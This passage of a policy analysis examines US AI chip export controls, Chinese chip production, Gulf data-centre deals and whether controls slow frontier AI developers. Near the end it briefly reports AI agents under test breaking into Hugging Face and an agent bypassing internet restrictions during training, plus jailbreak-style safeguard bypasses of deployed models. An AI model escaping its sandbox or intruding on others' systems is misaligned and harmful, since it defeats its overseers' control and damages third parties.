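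This output adds only slightly to the pace of AI worldwide. SMIC and CXMT don't make chips or memory for Nvidia, so whatever they produce for Huawei increases the world's compute without taking any from American developers.

### The chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Taiwan's TSMC, not a Chinese chipmaker, made many of the chips that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. American rules forbid TSMC to make advanced chips for Huawei, but in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, according to The Decoder.

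Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, so 2.9 million TSMC dies would be enough for about 1.45 million chips. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, about 1.3 million in total. In principle, TSMC's dies could have supplied all of them, so the growth in Huawei's shipments over those years is poor evidence that Chinese fabs were catching up.

The memory was foreign too. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and one examination of a 910C found a TSMC processor beside memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the remaining stock to run out in 2026. It estimates that 430,000 of that year's Ascend chips will use stockpiled or previously smuggled memory, and another 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unusual revenue jumps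 at two distributors of Samsung products.

That leaves about 990,000 chips whose memory is probably Chinese. At half an H100 each, they amount to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is a better guide to what China could sustain by itself. Most of the chips are the version with slower memory.

### The allied gap and the MATCH Act

The United States can't keep chipmaking tools from China on its own. American companies account for 41% of the value that toolmakers add worldwide, and European and Japanese companies for 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Where allied rules are looser, a Dutch or Japanese company can sell or repair tools that an American one can't. Supporters of new legislation say Chinese companies can also buy tools for an older fab and later move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s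 Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It also names five companies (SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the chipmaker Hua Hong) and covers all their fabs and subsidiaries, so they couldn't avoid the rules by setting up a new firm.

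A US bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls on chipmaking tools, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they refused, the Commerce Department would apply American restrictions to their companies' products.

Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but it isn't law yet. Negotiators softened a provision that would in effect have stopped ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China. The current version would instead require the company to get American permission.

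The Dutch government is lobbying against the act, and the European Commission also wants Congress to drop it. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in the outcome, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. A pseudonymous lithography specialist warns in Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines, a Chinese competitor could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. The change to licensing reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

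A ban on new DUV machines might hurt CXMT more than SMIC's production for Huawei. SMIC already has more capacity for advanced chips than Huawei needs for its AI chips, but CXMT needs lithography machines to expand, and the forecasts of Chinese output for 2028 and 2030 depend on CXMT's growth. A ban would also have effects well beyond AI, because fabs use DUV machines to print the 28-nanometre chips that go into cars and household electronics, and China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply.

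### What have the controls done to toolmakers?

American toolmakers warned that they would lose the money they needed for research if they couldn't sell to China. But SemiAnalysis, cited by ICLE, found in October 2024 that other customers had made up for lost Chinese orders within a few quarters, and that the first two years under controls had been among the best ever for American toolmakers.

This doesn't prove that the controls cost the toolmakers nothing, as they might have sold even more without the rules. Chinese fabs also lifted sales for a time by buying heavily in case restrictions tightened. China's share of ASML's sales is expected to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and Chinese suppliers are taking more of their home market. Any damage to Western toolmakers will probably come later than they first warned.

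### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips with better methods. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow connections by assigning 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and they wrote this part of the program at a lower level than CUDA. This kept the remaining units busy, but it left 15% of each chip's units unavailable for the model's own calculations.

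Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and the use of synthetic data (training text generated by AI models). It describes such innovations as rational responses to the controls. The best-known figure for those costs, $5 million to $6 million, leaves out earlier research, staff and whatever DeepSeek gained from other companies' models.

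Scarcity very probably caused the work on connections between chips, since a company with H100s would have had less need for it. The case for crediting the controls with the rest is weaker, because American developers also save a lot of money by training more efficiently, and algorithms were improving quickly before DeepSeek became well known. ICLE points out that the best engineers could have been doing other research if they hadn't been working around a hardware limit.

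Rivals can copy most of these savings, especially when a company publishes its model and describes its methods, as DeepSeek did. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a model. China's 2 million H100-equivalents would then do the work of 4 million, and America's 14 million would do the work of 28 million. Both countries could reach a given level of ability sooner, but the United States would still have seven times as much effective compute. Such methods make up for some of China's loss while speeding up the whole frontier. However, developers with better hardware gain little from methods that only help with slow connections.

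*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and takes this as evidence that no country can hold a lead in AI for long. But test scores don't measure how many users a developer can serve.

### When could Chinese chips replace the missing ones?

If China had kept its old one-fifth share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, it would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei's 880,000 would replace 19% of these, and including other Chinese designers would raise the share to about 24%. Both figures overstate the leakage the controls caused, since Huawei would have made some AI chips anyway.

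The share then falls to about 5% in 2028, when a fifth of Nvidia's output would be nearly 20 million H100-equivalents and Huawei would make 1 million. Chinese chipmakers can grow quickly and still fall further behind what China would have been able to buy. In the most optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's 12 to 18 million would replace 60–90% of that 2028 amount, but Nvidia's output will probably have grown again by then.

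Memory supply could improve within a few years, but lithography will take longer. If Langdao meets its own schedule, it will have a commercial light source between 2029 and 2031. Someone must then build a reliable machine around it, and a fab must learn to use the machine. Mass production with Chinese EUV machines therefore seems unlikely before the mid-2030s and could come much later, though stacked chips may reduce the need for EUV. According to American Action Forum, Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War also delayed their targets without stopping them permanently.

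Whether a delay of that length is useful depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to matter strategically, as Brookings also argues. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects China to win in the long term because of the restrictions, unless AI "does something in the short-term." If decisive advances come before 2030, Chinese chipmakers will probably be too late to offset the controls. If the advances come in the late 2030s, China may have its own supply of advanced chips, and the United States will have lost much of its power to restrict that supply.

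## Do other countries build their own AI capacity in response?

Countries that American chip controls didn't target, especially those in the Gulf, are building large data centres. These run mostly on American chips, and American companies will use much of the capacity. Cheap energy and state money explain the Gulf projects better than export rules do. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have directly limited such countries' access to chips, but the US government never enforced it, so we don't know how they would have reacted.

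### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that chips sold to third countries could end up in China, but American companies needed more sites and power than the United States alone could offer. BIS therefore used the rule to sort countries into three tiers.

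| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Norway and Taiwan | No limit for their own companies |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027 |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo | BIS would presume denial |

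Companies in middle-tier countries had two ways around their country's cap. They could import up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents without a licence, or apply for a special status that allowed about 320,000 by the end of 2027. That status required strict security and efforts to cut supply-chain ties with China. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

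CSIS calculates that the country cap would have covered only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Those chips are faster, so the country would still have had the same computing power on paper. But the cap was fixed while the leading developers' compute kept growing, so it would have become tighter over time. It equals about 0.25% of the world's present stock.

The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. The controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about ten times the scale of GPT-4. CSIS says the aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The chip caps alone might not have done that, because 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. However, one developer would have needed its country's entire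 allocation.

### What did critics predict?

CSIS expected middle-tier countries to first try to move up to the top tier. If they failed, some might move closer to China, and others might jointly build AI systems good enough to reduce their dependence on the United States. They couldn't simply switch to Chinese chips, because Huawei was too far behind Nvidia.

Middle-tier countries could more easily avoid the rule's restrictions by using open-weight models. The rule exempted weights that a developer had published, so these countries could run a strong open model without permission. Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, so CSIS warned that a rule meant to protect America's lead might make China the main supplier of AI models to much of the world.

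Defenders of the rule replied that most data-centre capacity was already in the United States and top-tier countries, and that few other countries had been serious competitors. CSIS answered that telling a country it will probably fail is different from forbidding it to try. That is a good argument for why countries would resent the rule, but it doesn't show that they would have trained frontier models without it.

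The Trump administration shared the diplomatic concern. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that BIS would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS said the rule burdened companies and had strained relations with countries given "second-tier" status. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented compute. The rescission also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

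### What can a rule that never took effect show?

BIS never enforced the caps, so later events can't confirm or refute the predictions about them. The four months between the rule's publication and the announcement that BIS wouldn't enforce it also provide little evidence, because planning a large data centre takes longer than that and buyers had reason to hope that a new president would drop his predecessor's rule.

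For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, it unintentionally left exporters unsure whether the old requirement still applied, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. BIS cleared up the confusion only in May 2026.

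Washington also struggled to write a replacement. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted rules that varied with project size. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received quick approval, while an organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would also have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

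### How did the Gulf get its chips?

Since October 2023, long before the Diffusion Rule, companies have needed American licences to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East, including the Gulf states, because American officials feared that the chips would go on to China. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* describes how G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had worked with Huawei, agreed in 2024 to switch to American technology as part of a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft. In this case, a country facing restrictions moved away from Chinese suppliers, probably because Washington could still offer it something better.

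Gulf buyers still needed licences under an older requirement after the US dropped the Diffusion Rule. CSIS had expected some of them to benefit from the rule because it would have guaranteed them an allocation. Without it, they had to negotiate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). If each company used its full allowance to buy GB300s, it would have the equivalent of about 133,000 H100s, nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country.

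The UAE has since gained much better terms under a BIS rule of 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Not needed |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing company | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Not needed |
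| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Needed, but BIS intends to look on applications favourably |
| Other companies | Needed, unless BIS approves the company by name |

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), says it could mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing their shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

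The UAE is the only member of its new export group that doesn't belong to the multilateral export-control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. BIS cited the country's help against Iran and its investments in the United States as reasons for including it. Some Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, influenced the chip approvals.

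Saudi Arabia has no comparable status, and Humain depends on a licence that BIS can revoke. Park thinks the UAE did better partly because it has closer defence ties with the United States and a resident American export-control officer.

### What has the Gulf built?

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which could eventually hold 5 gigawatts of data centres. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The other 4 gigawatts are still only plans, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

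The first chips had arrived by May 2026. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive at Khazna, the data-centre company involved, said that by August builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside. He promised to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. Khazna has an interest in sounding confident, and The National reported in October that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

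Assuming each GB300 uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, those 200 megawatts could run 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 380,000 H100s, or just under 2% of the world's present stock. All 5 gigawatts could run the equivalent of about 9.5 million H100s, but the world's stock would be far larger by the time anyone could build that much capacity.

War has made the later phases less certain. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. Reuters reported in September, according to The National, that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground. Each site would need its own power connection and cooling. Splitting up the chips can slow large training runs, so a dispersed network would be better suited to running finished models than to training large ones.

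Saudi Arabia is further behind. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that it would supply several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Humain later announced a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which would be its first outside the United States. A draft Saudi law would treat foreign companies' computer systems as "data embassies", subject only to the laws of the companies' home countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. The law would help the kingdom attract data centres, but the government would give up control over what happens inside them.

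### Did export rules or electricity draw these projects?

American companies do not seem to have gone abroad to escape export rules. Britain and Norway were both in the Diffusion Rule's top tier, so chips were easy to import there. Yet OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped a Norwegian site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It went ahead in the UAE, where chips needed American approval.

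Electricity is the UAE's main attraction. State-owned companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, so they can build quickly. One project will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with large batteries to deliver a constant gigawatt from 2027. A new gas plant will supply another gigawatt to data centres. The advantage is limited, because the full campus would add about a quarter to the country's electricity use, which was about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025.

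Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are queuing to connect to the American grid, and new AI campuses can wait years for power. A company that can't connect in one state is still allowed to buy chips and can install them in another state or in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI pulled back from an expansion at its Texas site, yet by April 2026 it said it had met its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States, though that total includes capacity it had only contracted. Even so, a freeze on grid connections in one state would probably move most projects to other states before it moved many overseas.

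While chips are scarce, data centres in the Gulf mostly change where chips run and add few to the world's total. But if American data centres run out of power while chips are available, Gulf electricity lets developers use chips that would otherwise sit idle, which speeds up AI development.

Export rules did affect the terms on which Gulf states built AI capacity. The licences for Saudi Arabia and the UAE reportedly required them to spend a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. So the controls may have sent some Gulf money to American data centres, the reverse of the displacement critics feared. Southeast Asia is the clearer case of controls creating demand abroad, because Chinese companies rented chips there that they couldn't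 import.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States?

Many governments want "sovereign compute", meaning data centres they can use and regulate without depending on another state. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 projects across 123 countries, representing about $360 billion in existing and planned investment. The number of new projects rose sharply in 2020, two years before the first broad chip controls, so the controls can't have started the trend.

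American companies operated projects accounting for 48% of investment, compared with 11% for domestic companies and 5% for Chinese companies. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was about 75%, and it was about the same for projects with reported AI uses. In 26 countries, American companies were identified as operators but Chinese companies were not, while the reverse was true in eight.

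The figures probably understate China's role, because Chinese projects are harder to find in public sources, but the American lead is too large for modest errors to reverse. Export controls can stop new shipments of chips. This lead means Washington could also affect chips installed years ago in foreign data centres, by giving orders to the American companies that operate them. A government that pays for a data centre on its own soil may therefore still depend on decisions made in Washington.

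### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States briefly restricted AI models themselves. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

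The two products used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public. An Amazon researcher had reported a way around those safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the order disproportionate. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both products for everyone. Its other models remained available.

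On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, and the exemption included foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. It didn't cover Fable 5. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access. The restrictions had lasted less than three weeks.

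The order's legal basis remains doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and another to stop exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat either a model or access to it as an export. The order also differed from the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, because Anthropic's foreign customers never received the weights and only sent requests to a model that Anthropic ran.

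The order showed other countries that more chips wouldn't protect their access to a foreign model. A government with a large Nvidia data centre would still have lost Mythos, because the company that controlled the model had to withdraw it. Three weeks was too short for anyone to build a replacement, but the order gave governments a reason to want models that foreign officials can't switch off.

### Can open-weight models fill the gap?

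An open-weight model meets that need better than a subscription does. Once a government has downloaded the weights, it can run the model on its own computers for as long as they work, even if the developer stops publishing. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. A government that chooses a Chinese model might be several months behind the American frontier, which matters little for office work but could matter a great deal for cyber defence.

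Downloading a model doesn't give a country the ability to make the next one. The country still depends on developers elsewhere to keep publishing models, and it needs its own engineers to check and adapt them. Open models therefore replace much of the access that a restriction removes, but only a small part of the capacity to advance AI.

The Gulf has not replaced American technology with this option. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that his country was "all in on American tech" and wasn't hedging, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), though he was speaking to an American audience whose government licensed the chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted by EnterpriseAM, says open models are among the things that will make the Gulf more independent over time. Huawei has also run a cloud service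 in Saudi Arabia since September 2023.

### Can a newcomer train a frontier model?

A Gulf company could soon have enough chips to train a capable model. GPT-4 needed about 25,000 A100s, or roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents, while G42's first licence alone allowed about 133,000 H100-equivalents. But GPT-4 is now well behind the frontier, and Anthropic rents about 300,000 H100-equivalents at a single site in Memphis, in addition to its other capacity. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a developer with 133,000 would be about six months behind one with 300,000, and further behind one with more.

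Chips are also only part of what a newcomer needs. British and French developers have skilled researchers and would have had unlimited access to American chips under the Diffusion Rule, yet the United States and China together hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Much of that lead must come from money, electricity, large numbers of customers and experience with earlier models, which looser export rules wouldn't provide.

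The Gulf states have the money and the electricity, but have mostly used them to join American projects. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Abu Dhabi also has its own AI university and research laboratory, so it could try to train a frontier model later. It would need to reserve a large cluster for its own researchers for months, and would still need the US government's permission to replace the chips.

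Some of the newest American rules could make independence harder. Under the November 2026 rule, a company can become an "authorized" designer of advanced chips only if its headquarters is in Taiwan or a country in certain allied groups. Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israeli companies, which face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. An excluded country that wanted to replace Nvidia's chips with its own designs could therefore need American approval before a foreign fab would deliver them.

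## Do the controls slow the leading developers?

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the frontier can keep advancing even if China falls further behind. Controls aimed at China probably sped these developers up slightly in 2026, because chips were scarce and American companies bought the ones China couldn't. The controls could also lead the developers to choose a slower pace, by giving them a lead large enough to pause, or a faster one, by encouraging talk of a race, but the evidence for either effect is much weaker.

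### Who gets the chips China can't buy?

As long as factories are making as many AI chips as they can, each chip denied to China goes to another buyer, most likely an American company.

The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives three conditions under which making chips for China takes capacity from American customers. The chips for both countries must share at least one input, that input must be scarce, and American customers must be next in line for it. The think tank judges that all three very probably held for new H200s in 2026. The H200 uses the same memory stacks as Nvidia's faster B200, and TSMC says its advanced production lines share 85–90% of their tools. In March 2026, while sales to China were stalled, Nvidia reportedly moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered.

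The exchange is uneven because the same inputs can make a better chip. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s is enough for 75,000 B200s, which together have about 1.7 times the processing power. If Nvidia makes the B200s instead, China loses 100,000 H100-equivalents and the world total rises by about 70,000. The leakage rate for the world would be about 170%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers can't raise output at all.

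Making chips for China has so far taken little compute from American customers. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026. The memory in those chips could have given American customers about 430,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the compute in the United States, which would have moved them forward by about a week. Most of the licensed chips that reached Hong Kong are still in storage there. Making chips for China that Beijing then kept out may therefore have left the world with less compute than a strict ban would have.

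A small gain could grow over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that more chips lead to better products, whose revenue developers can spend on research. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research, so extra chips would have let it run more experiments as well as serve more customers.

### How scarce are the chips?

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) found that electricity for data centres was the most common limit on growth in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production became the tightest limit in 2026. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced capacity was about three times what it could supply. Use of TSMC's 3-nanometre lines rose from about 70% of capacity in early 2025 to near or above 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom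 for more capacity.

CNAS relies heavily on statements by executives, and chip sellers have a reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply. Rental prices are stronger evidence. Renting an H100 now costs more than it did several years ago, although chips normally get cheaper as they age. The Institute for Progress found that the typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later.

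CNAS, which favours strict controls on China, describes the allocation of chips as "zero-sum". But phone makers use the same production lines, so extra chips for China need not come from other AI companies. If Nvidia took capacity from Apple to fill Chinese orders, phone buyers would lose out, and banning those orders would reduce the world's AI compute. However, AI companies have less and less capacity left to take from phones. SemiAnalysis, cited by the Institute for Progress, expects AI chips to use about 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

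The shortage could last for years. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix says the memory shortage could continue until 2030.

### When does a ban reduce the world's compute?

The answer depends on what limits the number of AI chips in use.

| Situation | What happens to a chip denied to China | World's usable compute |
|---|---|---|
| Factories can't make enough | Another customer buys it, or a better chip made from the same inputs | Unchanged or higher |
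| Factories have spare capacity | They make one chip fewer | Lower |
| Data centres outside China lack electricity | It waits for power, or nobody orders it | Lower for a time |
| The chip was designed only for China | Finished chips lose their market, but later inputs go into other chips | Lower at first |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so the April 2025 restriction left finished chips without an obvious buyer. This probably reduced the world's usable compute slightly for a few months. It probably affected future production less, because packaging and memory were already scarce and Nvidia could use them for other chips.

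Old stock can also go unused. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, when American companies preferred its newer chips. It sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of that year, down from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. The Institute for Progress therefore found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive Americans of chips. Chinese buyers reportedly offered about $27,000 each, while American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000. Some Americans might have bought the chips at the Chinese price. If so, a ban would have left those chips unused only until Nvidia lowered its price.

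### Nvidia's research and TSMC's expansion

Controls could slow all frontier developers if they left the leading chipmakers with too little money to improve their products. ITIF (2025) argued that frequent rule changes make it harder for American companies to compete, and that Washington penalised Nvidia for designing chips that had complied with the rules.

Nvidia's accounts show no shortage of money. Its revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, and expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no data-centre chip sales to China. A smaller market can also weaken the incentive to do research, but this matters little while Nvidia can sell nearly every new chip it makes to other buyers.

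The effect on factories is harder to rule out. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the boom ChatGPT had started. These were also the first two full years of the broad chip controls. CNAS blames the pandemic, when customers ordered more than they needed and chipmakers built too much. Memory makers were also losing money. But unrestricted Chinese orders might have made chipmakers confident enough to build more in 2023. Since a fab takes two to four years to build, the leading developers would then have had more chips in 2026. The controls could have slowed the frontier slightly this way, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

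American demand now gives suppliers much of that confidence. Nvidia has committed to spend $390 billion on supplies and production capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Most of the increase came from multi-year memory contracts. Chinese orders would add little unless American spending on AI fell sharply.

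### Does a bigger lead let developers slow down?

A developer with a rival a month behind may feel that it can't spend a month on extra testing. If controls push the rival back to a year behind, the developer could do the testing and still be ahead. For this to slow the frontier, the lead has to be large enough, the developer has to want to use it, and no other rival can be close.

The present US lead over China is longer than the delay that modest safety rules would cause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, assumes that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a lead he puts at one to two years. He estimates that safety laws like those in California and New York add about 1% to training costs, and that the next round might add another 1%. If compute grows fivefold a year, losing 2% of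 it sets developers back by less than a week. A six-month pause, however, would use up most of a seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept going.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have less capable American models to draw on. *America First*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar argument but calls it speculation. If this is right, American developers could pause for longer without losing their lead, even without stricter chip controls.

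Under a policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports the idea that a developer's lead affects whether it will pause. But Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies, and controls on China don't slow them.

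Talk of a race can also speed developers up by weakening regulation. Transformer reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned in 2024 that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Alexander notes that some of the people who oppose safety rules because of China also want to sell China chips. But Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018, before the controls began, that restricting American companies could put them behind Chinese ones, so people would probably keep making this argument if the controls ended.

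### The training pauses of 2026

The leading developers paused some training in 2026, but for reasons that had little to do with export controls. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

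In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Supporters of a slowdown argued that developers needed help to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could limit the pace of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of a need to slow down, but Axios concluded that no company could risk doing so alone. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company might prefer that everyone slowed down but would lose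 by going first.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

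The pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop training even when American rivals are close behind. They followed security failures rather than any change in the lead over China, so they don't show that the lead made them possible. The lead may have made the decision easier, but so might the fear of another break-in. A two-week pause in some training delays a developer by two weeks at most, and by less if its researchers and chips can do other work in the meantime.

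### Should people who want slower AI support the controls?

People who want AI to slow down disagree about whether holding China back helps. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that slower progress would be good overall, but warned against slowing the more careful developers more than the others. He expects a careful developer to be more likely to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, and to accept the extra burden of making its systems safe. He also thought it would probably be bad to slow Western developers more than Chinese ones.

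He also warned against adding rivals near the frontier. With more developers close together, each has less time to spare, and an agreement needs more participants. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* records the related worry that criticising AI companies mostly discourages the careful ones and lets reckless ones arrive first.

Controls on China fit both of Stein-Perlman's warnings if American developers are more careful. Some evidence suggests they are. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Both findings come from American sources, and refusing bad requests is only one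 part of safety. OpenAI's agents still broke into another company. Even if American developers are more careful, the controls only stop the number of rivals from growing and don't slow the leaders.

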